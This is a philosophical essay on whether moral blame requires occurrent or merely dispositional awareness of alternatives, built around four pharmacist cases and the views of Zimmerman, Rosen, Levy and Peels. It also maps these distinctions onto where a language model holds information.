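# Occurrent and Dispositional Awareness of Options in Humans and Language Models

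## What it means to be aware of an option

Philosophers usually name two conditions for being morally responsible for an act, meaning open to praise or blame for it. The control condition requires that the person acted freely enough. The epistemic condition covers what the person must know, believe or be able to realise. For a long time control got most of the attention because of the dispute over free will and determinism, and the epistemic condition looked easy by comparison. Fernando Rudy-Hiller's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how that changed over some twenty years, as philosophers noticed that modest-looking requirements on awareness could rule out much of the blame people assign in ordinary life.

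To be blameworthy, a person might have to be aware that they could have done something else. It seems unfair to blame someone for not taking a way out that they didn't know existed. But a person can be aware of an option in several ways. They may be thinking about it right now. They may have learned about it years ago and be able to recall it if asked. Or they may never have thought of it, but would if they stopped for ten seconds. Philosophers disagree about how much of this awareness blame requires, and the disagreement now also applies to language models, which can hold the same piece of information in several different places.

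### One prescription, four pharmacists

On a Friday evening, a pharmacist reads a prescription for a blood thinner at a dose well above the usual range. She can see that it might cause serious bleeding. But the patient has run out of tablets, and a weekend without them is also risky, so sending him away with nothing is not obviously right. She could phone the doctor, who would spot the mistake at once. She fills the prescription without calling, and by Sunday the patient is in hospital.

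Suppose this happens in four pharmacies. Anne has the call in mind. She looks at the telephone, thinks she ought to ring, and decides not to bother because it is nearly closing time.

Beth has phoned doctors about odd prescriptions dozens of times, but tonight it doesn't occur to her to call. Even a slight cue, such as a ringing telephone or a colleague asking whether she was sure about the prescription, would remind her, and she would pick up the phone.

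Carla has the same training and experience as Beth. Her shop is full, an alarm is going off and a customer is shouting at her. She even asks herself what else she could do, but nothing comes to mind. An hour later, at home, she remembers what else she could have done.

Dina never learned that she could call a doctor to query a prescription. Where she trained, pharmacists dispensed whatever the doctor had written.

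All four do the same thing, with the same result and the same worry about the dose, but they differ in their awareness of one option. Most people would presumably blame Anne without much thought and hesitate more over each of the others, and it is hard to say where blame should stop.

### What there is to be aware of

Rudy-Hiller distinguishes four things an agent may need to be aware of: the act, its moral significance, its consequences and its alternatives.

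Being aware of the act means being aware of it under a description that matters. If the wholesaler put the wrong tablets in the box, a pharmacist could know that she was handing over a box without realizing that she was handing over an overdose.

Moral significance is more contested. Some philosophers, such as Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman, think the agent must believe that the act is wrong, all things considered. Others, such as Elizabeth Harman, think the agent only needs to be aware of what makes it wrong, for instance that it will hurt someone, even if she never concludes that it is wrong. Philosophers also disagree about how specifically the agent must foresee the consequences. Zimmerman has held that she must foresee the kind of event that happened, here a bleed, while John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini require only that she foresee something more general, such as that the patient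 might be harmed.

An agent is aware of alternatives when they grasp, in some form, that another permissible course of action is open. The philosopher Neil Levy made this awareness a requirement in his book *Hard Luck* (2011), in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Levy allowed that agents may not need real alternatives when they act, but wrote that "they do need epistemic access to a range of alternatives". They must have believed that alternatives were available and understood why those alternatives mattered.

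Levy's requirement thus depends on which options the agent believes she has, not on which she actually has. Suppose a storm had cut Anne's telephone line without her noticing. She could not have made the call, but she still meets the requirement because she turned down what she took to be a way out. Dina has a working telephone on the counter but does not meet the requirement, at least for the call.

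The belief also need not amount to knowledge. In Rosen's example, Dorfman poisons his wife's tea with arsenic from a chemist notorious for passing off sugar as arsenic, but this time the arsenic is real. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he doesn't strictly know what he is putting in the cup, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. So most recent writers treat awareness as a kind of belief, usually a true one, though Zimmerman and Ishtiyaque Haji think that even a false belief in one's own wrongdoing can be enough for blame.

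In *Ignorance, alternative possibilities, and the epistemic conditions for responsibility*, Sartorio (2016) rejects the requirement about alternatives, arguing that an agent can be blameworthy even if the agent believes she could not have done otherwise, as long as that belief does not interfere with her deliberation.

The four items are less independent than they look in a list. Dina thinks she must choose between a risky dose and no medicine at all, and she may honestly conclude that the risky dose is the lesser evil. Her ignorance of the option to telephone would then keep her from believing that filling the prescription is wrong overall. So if blame requires a belief about overall wrongness, a philosopher who removes alternatives from the list may still need them under moral significance. If blame requires only awareness of what makes the act wrong, Dina has that awareness because she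 knows about the bleeding, and her ignorance of the option to telephone would have to excuse her in some other way.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* gives much the same list, including the belief that an act has an alternative, and adds knowing how to perform the act. Having an option also requires this knowledge. If a pharmacist believes that someone could reach the doctor on a Friday night but has no idea how to do so, it is doubtful that she has the option in any sense that would make her blameworthy for not taking it.

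### Direct and derivative blame

In a variation on Dina's case, she received an invitation last spring to a course on querying prescriptions. She knew what the course was for and that she ought to go, but she threw the letter away because she wanted the Saturday off. Her ignorance on Friday evening now looks like a poor excuse. We can blame her for throwing the letter away and, because of that, for the overdose.

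Blame of this kind is derivative because it rests on blame for an earlier act or omission, while direct blame does not. Holly Smith would call throwing the letter away a "benighting act", one that leaves the agent ignorant later on, and philosophers speak of tracing the later wrong back to it.

Miller explains in *The Epistemic Condition* that defenders of tracing usually require the later ignorance, and the wrong that came of it, to have been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the earlier act. For example, a doctor who skips a patient's chart can foresee missing a reason not to prescribe a drug. Miller suspects that tracing theorists are committed to a stricter condition. If blameless ignorance excuses, it should also excuse a person who blamelessly failed to foresee what was foreseeable. Only results that the agent actually foresaw would then count, and tracing would apply to far fewer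 cases. The standard account traces blame for the overdose to culpable ignorance, and blame for the ignorance to the discarded letter. Yates (2025), in *Culpable Ignorance and Causal Deviance*, argues that blame for an ignorant wrong need not always depend on blame for the ignorance itself.

Derivative blame can obscure whether someone can be directly blameworthy for not taking an option that stayed out of mind. If Beth had been up drinking until four in the morning, or Carla had sent her assistant home to save money, it would be easy to blame them for those earlier choices without settling that question. So assume that all four women slept, staffed the shop properly and went to the courses on offer. Any blame for Friday evening must then be direct. On the strictest view, only Anne deserves it. On the capacity view, an agent can be directly blameworthy without awareness if they could and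 should have been aware, so Beth could be blameworthy too, and possibly Carla.

### Having an option in mind and having it in store

The old distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief separates Anne from Beth. Eric Schwitzgebel introduces it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Belief* (2006) through ordinary talk about dispositions. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, as long as there are conditions under which she would run one, but "Corina is running a six-minute mile" is true only while she is running it. Similarly, Harry has thought for years that plaid ties are hideous, though the judgment comes to the front of his mind only now and then. He believes it occurrently when it does, and dispositionally the rest of the time.

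Occurrent awareness, which Anne has, is awareness that is active in the agent's thinking at the time of action. Dispositional awareness, which Beth has, is a stored belief that is not active at that time but could become active. At any moment, people are aware of very little occurrently and a great deal dispositionally, so whether blame requires occurrent or only dispositional awareness makes a large practical difference.

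Carla is harder to classify. If anyone has the stored belief, she does, yet when she asked herself the question, no answer came to mind. The closest case in the literature is the example that opens *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (Rose and Schaffer 2012). Kate, a student, has memorised the year in which Queen Elizabeth died. She reaches that question last, the teacher announces that one minute remains, and she panics. Her mind goes blank and, feeling that she is only guessing, she writes down 1603, which is correct.

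Rose and Schaffer hold that Kate believes the answer dispositionally all along. She stored the date while studying, and presumably a minute of panic has not destroyed the memory. She also gets the answer right, which can hardly be luck. One objection is that a person disposed to recall something would recall it when asked. Rose and Schaffer reply that an outside factor can mask a disposition. A fragile glass in good packaging doesn't break when someone hits it, but it is still fragile. Similarly, panic masks Kate's disposition to recall the date without removing it.

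The reply applies only partly to Carla. She has also had the training, and she also remembers later. But Kate's stored belief seems to guide what she writes, whereas Carla's is idle on Friday evening, when nothing she does shows any trace of the call. One can accept that Carla has dispositional awareness of the option and still doubt that it helped her. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) note in *Belief* that some stored beliefs are easier to access than others and that different prompts bring them back. Dispositional awareness therefore covers a wide range of cases, with Beth near one end and Carla near the other.

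Ordinary usage doesn't decide the matter. Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel surveyed people about Kate's story and four others like it, and 77 per cent of the answers credited the character with knowledge, while 41 per cent credited them with belief. Rose and Schaffer then asked each participant both questions about Kate, and 18 out of 35 said that she knew the date but didn't believe it. When they reworded the question to bring out the stored sense of "believe", people went back to treating whatever Kate knew as something she also believed. People tend to answer in the sense that the wording brings out, so this result is weak evidence that the stored sense is the right one. It does suggest that "believe" has both a stored and an occurrent sense, and that two people arguing over whether Carla "was aware" that she could ring may each be right in their own sense.

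### Options nobody has stored

So far, a pharmacist has either had the call stored in memory or lacked it. But people would readily agree to many things that are neither on their minds nor stored in memory. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets will agree that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, and it is implausible that each of these is stored as a separate item. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's example is that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. You would have agreed with that yesterday, though you had very likely never considered it until just now.

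*Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (Robert Audi, 1994) distinguishes the two states named in its title. An agent with a dispositional belief already has the belief and only needs to retrieve it. An agent with a disposition to believe has not yet formed the belief but is ready to form it on considering the question. The two can look identical from outside, because the person says yes when asked in both cases.

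Some philosophers draw the line elsewhere. Rose and Schaffer define dispositional belief as information available to mind, and they accept that an ordinary person may have infinitely many such beliefs, including truths of arithmetic she has never considered. Their definition includes much of what Audi would call dispositions to believe. Others speak of "tacit" or "implicit" belief and require that the content follow swiftly from something the person explicitly believes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief points out, swiftness comes in degrees, so this requirement draws no sharp line between what a person tacitly believes and what she could merely work out. The distinction also relies on the idea that beliefs are stored in the mind. Some philosophers think that having a belief just is showing a certain pattern in what one does, says and feels, and for them it matters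 much less whether anything was stored beforehand.

This matters much more for options than for planets, because people work out so many of their options on the spot. Ringing the doctor is a standard step that pharmacists learn, so it makes sense to ask whether Beth has it stored in memory. But on that Friday evening she could also have handed over two days' worth of tablets at the normal dose, rung the hospital's duty pharmacist, or asked the patient to read out the label on his old bottle. She may never have thought of any of these, yet she might have come up with all three in half a minute if she had asked herself what else she could do.

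Dina's case needs more detail for the same reason. Nobody taught her that she could call the doctor, but the surgery's number is at the top of the prescription and the telephone is beside the till. If someone had asked her whether she could call, she might have said that she supposed so. She would have formed that belief as she spoke, and until then she had only a disposition to believe it. Alternatively, her training may have convinced her that pharmacists must never question a prescription, in which case she lacks even the disposition. In both versions of the case she "never learned that calling was possible", but it is not obvious that she is equally blameless in both.

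If awareness of alternatives includes every disposition to believe, then nearly every competent adult is aware of nearly every simple option, and the requirement excuses almost nobody. If it includes only stored beliefs, it seems to excuse too easily a person who acts badly in an unfamiliar situation, where she would have to think up every decent option. Counting the disposition is also awkward because it yields a belief only when the agent considers the question, and very often her failure to consider it is what went wrong. Beth failed to bring to mind a belief she already had, but a person with only the disposition had no belief yet to bring to mind, so if she is at fault, it must be for not having stopped to think.

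Whether someone is aware of an option also depends on how specific the option has to be. Even at the worst moment, Carla surely believed that there must be something else she could do, which is why she asked herself the question. If a belief that general satisfies Levy's requirement, she meets it, and perhaps Dina does too, but neither does if the agent must have a particular permissible course of action in mind. The same dispute arises over whether an agent must foresee a specific consequence, such as a bleed, or only some harm. A philosopher who accepts a general belief in one case would need a reason to require a specific one in the other.

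### The same questions about a language model

A language model is a computer system trained on a large amount of text to produce more, and many now also act by sending messages or running programs. Older philosophical writing about belief in machines dealt with thermostats and chess computers. Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe that those counted as believers only on theories that require little more than the right pattern of behaviour, and that language models may count on a wider range of theories if their internal representations prove complex enough. Researchers can ask where a model holds information about an option without first deciding whether it believes anything or is conscious.

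There are four places to look for a language model's awareness of an option. The model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that store what it has learned, and they ordinarily stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its context window is the text it can use when it produces its next output, such as its instructions, any documents it has received and the conversation so far. Activations are the temporary internal values that the model computes from its weights and the text in its context window. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text the model generates for itself before its answer or action.

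A language model in the pharmacist's place checks prescriptions for a chain of shops and can approve them or send a query to the doctor. Its weights may store the general fact that pharmacists query unusual doses, and the instructions in its context window may mention the query function. While it processes this particular prescription, its activations may carry information about querying, and its written reasoning may mention asking the doctor. Any of these can be present without the others.

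A reasonable first guess is that a model's weights correspond to dispositional awareness, and its activations or written reasoning to occurrent awareness. But the context window has no good counterpart inside a human head. It is closer to a notice on the wall above Beth's counter, which she may or may not take in. A model may also be unable to produce a fact when it needs it, even if the fact is in the weights, so it can be in something like Carla's position as well as Beth's. An option that appears in neither the weights nor the instructions can still appear in the written reasoning, because the model may work it out there, as Dina might have done with the surgery's number in front of her.

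## Whether the option must be consciously in mind

Beth knows that pharmacists can phone doctors, but the thought didn't cross her mind on Friday evening. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Carl Ginet would say she isn't directly blameworthy, as Neil Levy would have for a time, because they think a belief that is out of mind when a person acts can't make her blameworthy for what she does. Ishtiyaque Haji, Rik Peels and Kevin Timpe think a stored belief is often enough. Most of the arguments on either side are about the belief that an act is wrong, and they apply only partly to the belief that another option is available.

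### Zimmerman's argument

Zimmerman made the case for conscious belief in an article of 1997, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. His argument has four steps:

1. If a belief is not occurrent, the agent can't act intending to heed it, and she can't act intending to ignore it either.
2. An agent with neither intention isn't acting deliberately on the belief or deliberately in spite of it.
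3. In that case, the belief has no part in her reason for acting.
4. An agent is culpable for an act only if her belief about its wrongness has a part in her reason for acting.

So nobody is directly culpable, or blameworthy, for a wrong act unless they are thinking at the time that it is wrong.

Anne fits this account well. She thinks that she ought to ring the doctor, so she can go along with the thought or set it aside, and she sets it aside. If the thought had not come to mind, she would have had nothing to set aside. Zimmerman counts a belief as part of an agent's reason if she acts on it or despite it. Anne's belief that she ought to ring is part of her reason in this broad sense, even though it counts against what she does.

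It seems right that one can't set out to ignore something one isn't thinking about. Zimmerman's extension of this idea to the agent's reasons is harder to accept, because people act for many reasons that they don't stop to consider. Peels (2011), in *Tracing Culpable Ignorance*, gives the example of a lecturer who tells a class that Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859. The lecturer says this because it is true, because students ought to know it, because there are students in the room, and because telling people things is a way of passing on knowledge. Nobody runs through all these reasons before speaking, but the lecturer still acts on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the example of someone who consciously thinks that it is time for a break from work and sets off for the park. She also believes that the park is pleasant, that her friends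 often go there and that there is usually some amusing performance to watch. These beliefs can help explain why she went even if none of them crossed her mind.

Zimmerman had already allowed that a person who does wrong deliberately but out of routine can be culpable without having the wrongness in mind. Peels objects that the remark about Darwin is not a habit, since the lecturer may never have made it before. If Zimmerman stretches "habitual" to cover it, then much of what people do, perhaps most of it, is habitual, and stored beliefs can make them culpable for all of it.

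But the lecture and park examples probably don't prove as much as Peels needs. In both, the stored beliefs favour what the agent does. A belief that an act is wrong counts against it, so the agent would have to act despite the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a case. John plans to attack Mary and consciously thinks only about how to do it without getting caught. In the background he believes that the attack is wrong, and he goes ahead despite that belief. But "despite" could mean only that John has the belief and attacks her anyway, which would be true even if the belief had no effect on him. It could also mean that he overrides the belief, which Zimmerman would say he can't do without thinking of it.

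Haji's example of a self-deceived tax evader supports the critics better. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Susan's libertarian friends keep telling her that she has no duty to pay taxes because the government is illegitimate. She doesn't find their arguments very convincing, but she badly wants to fit in, so she comes to judge that she shouldn't pay. She still believes that not paying is wrong, all things considered. This belief opposes what she does, and it seems to play a role in her thinking, because without it she would have had nothing to deceive herself about. Zimmerman could answer that Susan's real fault was talking herself into this judgment, and that she is to blame for the unpaid taxes only if she knew at some point that talking herself into it was wrong. But self-deception usually works because the person doesn't notice it, so this answer would excuse many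 people like Susan.

Zimmerman also needs the claim that a belief can make an agent culpable only if it is part of her reason for acting. Peels in effect rejects this too when he says that a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and gives the child milk is to blame for not bringing the allergy to mind. The belief about the allergy is no part of the babysitter's reason for pouring the milk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman objected in *Ignorance as a Moral Excuse* (2017) that failing to recall something is not a moral failing, and so reflects nothing morally objectionable in the person's will. He and Levy have both also argued that a person who knowingly defies what she thinks morality demands incurs a particular kind of culpability. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out other kinds.

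### Ignorance and reasonable expectations

In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) reaches much the same position by considering ignorance. He describes the standard wrongdoer as someone who freely and deliberately does what they know is wrong. People who don't fit this description have an excuse, unless their failure to fit it was the foreseeable result of an earlier wrong for which they are culpable. Ed, who strays onto private land although he has been watching for signs, has an excuse. More surprisingly, so does Smith, an American father around 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughters'. Everyone whose opinion Smith respects thinks as he does, and Rosen says Smith would have had to invent a new sensibility for himself to see any reason to act differently.

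Neither man's case is like Beth's, because Ed has no belief, stored or active, that he is trespassing, and Smith has none that he is treating his daughters unfairly. Their excuse extends to Beth only if a person counts as ignorant of something she believes but isn't thinking about. Rosen required occurrent belief in a 2004 article, and Zimmerman wrote in 2017 that someone without it counts as ignorant when we decide whether to blame them. Peels replies that the babysitter surely knew about the allergy. Most people would say the same, and they would probably also say that Beth knew she could phone. So the appeal to ignorance doesn't settle Beth's case without a further argument for requiring conscious belief.

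In his 2000 version, Ginet also requires occurrent belief and adds that the belief must be reasonable or justified. This would apparently excuse Dorfman, the poisoner who trusts a notoriously dishonest chemist about the arsenic, unless Dorfman had never heard of the chemist's reputation. Clarke points out in *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense* that Ginet didn't conclude that most ordinary blame is mistaken, although his argument is very similar to Zimmerman's.

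Levy has a further argument, which begins with control. Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, remarks that people don't control the blades of grass they crush and bend as they walk, because they don't know what they are doing to them. If responsibility requires control, it therefore requires knowing what one is doing. Levy (2009) restated the point in terms of what it is reasonable to expect of people. A person is blameworthy only if it was reasonable to expect her to meet the standard she broke. This is reasonable only if she could have met it rationally and not just by luck. What she can do rationally depends on the reasons she thinks she has, because she has nothing else to reason with.

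Levy was replying to William FitzPatrick, whose example is Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are aggressive but permissible. Given his beliefs, Potter has no reason to change. But he also has no stored belief that he is doing wrong, so the case isn't evidence against dispositional awareness. Levy extends the argument in a footnote, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he writes that it is reasonable to expect of people only what they can do by "an explicit reasoning procedure", and that in explicit reasoning nobody can deliberately follow reasons they are unaware of.

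This is a difficulty for Haji, who thinks that a drinker called Tara may be blameworthy for her third gin and tonic even if it doesn't occur to her that getting drunk is wrong. She believes that it is wrong, and an observer might well say she knows she shouldn't drink it. But Levy would ask how she could reason her way to putting down the glass when she isn't thinking of the one belief that would stop her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests some replies. It may be reasonable to expect her to stop because the belief would ordinarily come to mind in her situation, or because she is consciously alert in some other way. Haji's side could also reject the conclusion that she isn't blameworthy, because accepting it would require giving up too much ordinary blame.

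Robichaud (2014), in *On Culpable Ignorance and Akrasia*, argues instead that Levy's conception of rationality is at fault. In his example, a driver thinks it would be good to check her brake lights but doesn't think that she has to. She skips the check, the lights fail and someone dies. Robichaud holds that the thought gave her enough reason to make checking rational, and that it was therefore reasonable to expect her to check. Levy, in *Culpable ignorance*, defends a stricter standard, on which we can reasonably expect people to take an opportunity to find something out only if they judge that they ought to. He worries that when someone's reasons allow either choice, something trivial about her or her surroundings will decide between them, and that it is unreasonable to expect people to do what they would do only by chance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theories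 of free will, by contrast, treat a decision between conflicting reasons as a model case of control.

The driver has the brake lights in mind, so this dispute concerns what an agent must think about an option she is already considering. If Anne had thought "I could ring the doctor" without thinking that she ought to, she would have had the option consciously in mind, but Levy in 2009 would still have had grounds for excusing her.

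### Blame for clear-eyed wrongdoing only

If Zimmerman and Rosen are right, people are directly blameworthy only for clear-eyed wrongdoing, which means doing something while consciously believing that it is wrong, all things considered. Philosophers also call this clear-eyed akrasia, from the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment. On their view, any other wrongdoer can be blameworthy only because of an earlier act, and since the same condition applies to that act, all blame must trace back to clear-eyed wrongdoing.

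Few people meet this condition, and even Anne may not. Suppose she thinks that morally she ought to ring, but that getting home on time matters more tonight. Rosen would say that she is then ignorant in another way, because she fails to see how much weight moral reasons carry. Or suppose she first thinks she must ring, but has persuaded herself by the time she reaches for the tablets that it will probably be fine. Rosen calls this ordinary weakness of will and distinguishes it from akrasia, because her judgment has changed before she acts. He thinks the two are very hard to tell apart, even in one's own case. Anne is directly blameworthy only if she still thinks, as she fills the prescription, that she should not be filling it.

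Zimmerman and Levy conclude that blameworthy people are much rarer than people suppose. Rosen concludes that nobody can be confident that a particular person is blameworthy. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate*, notes that Rosen's conclusion requires a further premise, that we never know that clear-eyed akrasia has occurred. This premise is strong, since someone who remembers thinking "I really shouldn't" while pressing send on an unkind message has at least some evidence that she acted akratically.

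Peels doubts that clear-eyed wrongdoing is so rare. Students often know that they ought to be preparing for an exam, and police officers often know that they ought to gather more evidence. Such duties are easy to break knowingly because the person can't see exactly what harm will result. Peels also argues that a long chain of culpable acts is likely to include a clear-eyed one. If a culpable act has a 95 per cent chance of resting on an earlier culpable act, the chance that the chain goes back two steps is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, and by the fourteenth step it is below half. If the argument is correct, it preserves much derivative blame, but it doesn't show that Beth is to blame, since she has no earlier fault.

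In *Hard Luck* (2011), Levy went further than Zimmerman or Rosen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he excused even clear-eyed wrongdoers, arguing that they either act from ignorance after all or are subject to a kind of luck that removes responsibility. So the book makes occurrent belief necessary for blame, but also holds that nobody who meets this condition deserves blame.

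Alexander Guerrero, Timpe and Robichaud have all objected that if blame requires conscious belief, people can escape it by not thinking. A pharmacist who prefers not to know whether she is doing wrong could avoid blame by keeping her mind on the labels and the till, while a more conscientious colleague who asks herself the question and then gives in to tiredness would be fully open to blame. Zimmerman can partly answer this, because someone who decides not to think about a question she knows she ought to consider knowingly does wrong, and may then be to blame for what follows. But many people avoid awkward questions out of habit, without ever deciding to, and may never have thought it was wrong. Zimmerman has to accept that they have an excuse, and that it is a better one the more thoroughly the habit has taken hold. This doesn't refute him, since nothing guarantees that the truth about who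 deserves blame will give people good incentives.

Zimmerman does accept it. According to a review of *Perspectives on Ignorance from Moral and Social Philosophy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2017 paper in that volume defends what he calls the origination thesis. This thesis holds that culpability for an act done in ignorance must originate in willing wrongdoing for which the person is directly culpable. He admits in the paper that people seldom check for such wrongdoing before they blame someone, and he considers this a fault in how they blame. He also argues against attributionists, who hold people responsible for whatever expresses who they are. Zimmerman (2022) defends the same position at book length, and a review reposted by Philosophy News quotes him as calling it "pretty radical".

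Peels thinks philosophers should give up a practice as central as blame only if every premise of the argument against it is at least as convincing as the ordinary belief that people are often blameworthy. Zimmerman and Rosen are more willing to give up ordinary judgments that conflict with their theory. Zimmerman's 1997 argument fails by Peels's standard, because the claim that inactive beliefs play no part in a person's reasons is false in the lecturer's case, and the narrower claim about beliefs that oppose the act is uncertain at best. Someone who gives less weight to ordinary judgments could still be persuaded by Levy's argument from reasonable expectations, since it doesn't depend on either claim.

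### The same argument about options

Levy's *Hard Luck* discusses the belief that an act is wrong and the belief that something else is possible separately, in passages about thirty pages apart. He requires the belief about wrongness to be occurrent. He also requires a belief about alternatives, but doesn't say in that passage that it must be occurrent. The claim that blame requires having an alternative consciously in mind is an inference from the two passages combined.

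Part of it is reasonable. If a person consciously thinks that she should not do something, all things considered, she presumably also believes that she could refrain. But she may take this for granted without thinking about it, and the belief need not include any specific alternative. A pharmacist who keeps thinking "I shouldn't be doing this" while she counts out the tablets has the conscious belief in wrongdoing that Levy asked for, even if she has no idea what else she might do.

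Zimmerman's argument might fill the gap if it also works for options. Applied to Beth, it would run like this:

1. If Beth's belief that she could phone the doctor is not occurrent, she can't act intending to take that option, and she can't act intending to pass it up.
2. With neither intention, she doesn't deliberately take the option or deliberately pass it up.
3. In that case, her belief that she could phone has no part in her reason for filling the prescription.
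4. She is culpable for filling it only if that belief has a part in her reason.

Beth can't intend to pass up a telephone call that hasn't occurred to her, so the argument's first step seems right. Someone else might say to herself, "I don't care what else I could do, I'm filling this and going home." She intends to pass up every alternative, including ones she hasn't thought of, and she seems thoroughly blameworthy. But unlike Beth, she is thinking that there are alternatives. It also follows, more or less from the meaning of the words, that Beth doesn't deliberately pass up the call.

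Peels is right that stored beliefs can be part of someone's reasons, so the claim about reasons is false as a general rule. Suppose a pharmacist fills doubtful prescriptions without much worry because she knows, at the back of her mind, that she can always ring the patient in the morning. Beth's stored belief about ringing the doctor has no such effect. She would have acted in exactly the same way if she had never learned about such calls, so Zimmerman is still right about her. Haji's tax case doesn't change this. A pharmacist who feels uneasy and avoids looking at the telephone may be deceiving herself much as Susan does, but the call has not occurred to Beth.

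The remaining claim, that Beth is culpable only if her belief about the option plays a part in her reason, is much less plausible for options than for wrongness. The belief that an act is wrong counts against doing it, so a person who does it anyway can be defying morality as she understands it. But someone choosing lunch can believe that she could have any of a dozen other dishes without that belief counting against her choice, and she defies nothing by passing them up. So even if culpability comes from knowing defiance, that gives no reason to think that a belief about options must figure in the agent's reasons, unless she also believes that she ought to take one of them.

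Carolina Sartorio argues that blame doesn't require belief in alternatives at all, and the cases she uses also provide a counterexample. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Jones is set on shooting Smith out of revenge. Partway through, he discovers that a neuroscientist will make him do it if he falters, so he now believes that he has no alternative. But the discovery makes no difference to him, and he shoots Smith for his own reasons. Sartorio thinks that he may well be blameworthy. One reply is that Jones still believes he has a small alternative, which is to shoot Smith because the neuroscientist makes him rather than for his own reasons. That might save Levy's requirement that the agent believe in some alternative, but it would not save the restated premise, because a belief that makes no difference to Jones's choice can hardly be part of his reason for it.

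So Zimmerman's argument gives no good reason to require that an option be consciously in mind. Levy's argument is better. If we can reasonably expect people to do only what they can reach by reasoning, and Beth reasons only about filling the prescription or sending the patient away, then it seems unreasonable to expect her to do anything else. But reasoning about what to do normally includes looking for options. Beth can ask herself what else she could do, and if she does, the call will come to mind. Levy has to say whether its coming to mind is part of her reasoning or just luck. If it is part of her reasoning, she could have reached the call by a procedure she was free to begin, so she didn't need to have it in mind already. If it is luck, nobody can reasonably expect anyone to remember anything, which is very hard to believe. Levy's later test of easy retrieval makes it unnecessary to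 choose between these extremes.

Beth can also see that the dose might cause serious bleeding, which is an obvious reason to look for a safer course. Mr. Potter, by contrast, sees nothing wrong with his methods, and Tara isn't thinking about anything that would make her stop. By Robichaud's standard, Beth's worry about the dose is probably enough to make it reasonable to expect her to pause and think. By Levy's, she would also have to judge that she ought to pause. The dispute over the driver's brake lights therefore applies to Beth too, and Robichaud seems to be right here. If people can see that they are about to do something dangerous, others can ordinarily expect them to look for alternatives, even if they haven't separately thought that they have a duty to look.

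Options can still matter a great deal to a theorist who requires only a conscious belief in wrongdoing. Stealing a wallet looks wrong to a thief whether or not he is thinking about what else he could do, because he can simply leave it alone. But Beth, like Dina, may judge the risky dose to be the lesser evil while she isn't thinking of the call, and then she doesn't consciously believe she is doing wrong. So Zimmerman and Rosen would in practice require her to have the call in mind, but only because her judgment of the dose depends on it.

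### Anne and Beth

Zimmerman and Rosen would blame Anne, provided she thinks, as she fills the prescription, that filling it without ringing is wrong overall. If she thinks closing time matters more, Rosen would excuse her. Levy in 2011 would have excused her either way, because he held that nobody deserves blame. Haji and Peels would blame her without needing to know exactly what she was thinking at the last moment, since she clearly believed she ought to ring.

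None of the philosophers who require conscious belief would directly blame Beth, though they needn't approve of her. Levy distinguishes between finding a fault in someone and holding her at fault for it, so he could call her an inattentive pharmacist, and her employer could send her for retraining, without either of them blaming her for the overdose. Zimmerman's exception for routine probably doesn't apply to her, even though filling prescriptions is routine. It covers people who do wrong deliberately but by habit, such as a pharmacist who decided years ago never to ring anyone after six, and Beth has made no such decision.

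Haji and Peels can both say that Beth meets the epistemic condition, because she has a stored belief that pharmacists ought to query such doses. To defend that verdict, they need the ground on which Peels blames the babysitter, that she had the belief and could and should have brought it to mind. They can't say that Beth's belief shaped her reasons, as the lecturer's beliefs did, or that she had to deceive herself to get around it, as Susan did. It is hard to say what would excuse Beth, since it was a quiet Friday evening and a ringing telephone would have been enough to remind her.

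## Levy's later test of easy retrieval

In 2011 Levy thought that people were directly blameworthy for an act only if they were thinking at the time that it was wrong. Levy (2014) drops this condition in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*. He requires only information that the agent could easily bring to mind and use, which is a weaker condition than a conscious thought but a stronger one than a stored belief.

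He also changed his mind about what the agent has to be aware of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hard Luck* required a belief that the act is wrong, whereas the later book requires awareness of the facts that give the act its moral significance, such as that it will injure someone. Levy calls this the consciousness thesis. The agent needs to be aware of only some of these facts, and what counts is how she takes things to be. Garrett (2014), in *Neil Levy, Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, quotes Levy's example of a donor who deserves no praise for giving to a good cause because the donor thought the collecting box was for one that promotes cannibalism.

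Levy still believes that luck prevents anyone from deserving blame. *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso, 2015) explains why he nevertheless wrote a book arguing that blame requires consciousness. He expects more people to accept this than to accept that nobody is ever blameworthy, and he thinks fewer people will be blamed unjustly if he persuades them. So he uses the requirement to show who has an excuse, and meeting it isn't enough to make someone blameworthy.

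### What counts as personally available

Levy calls information personally available to an agent when she can "effortlessly and easily retrieve it for use in reasoning" and it is online, meaning that it is already guiding what she does. Retrieval is easy if a large range of ordinary cues would bring the information back without special help, such as a leading question. Personal availability is stricter than dispositional awareness. Many adults, for example, are dispositionally aware of a French word they learned at school but would produce it only if someone supplied the first syllable, so it isn't personally available to them.

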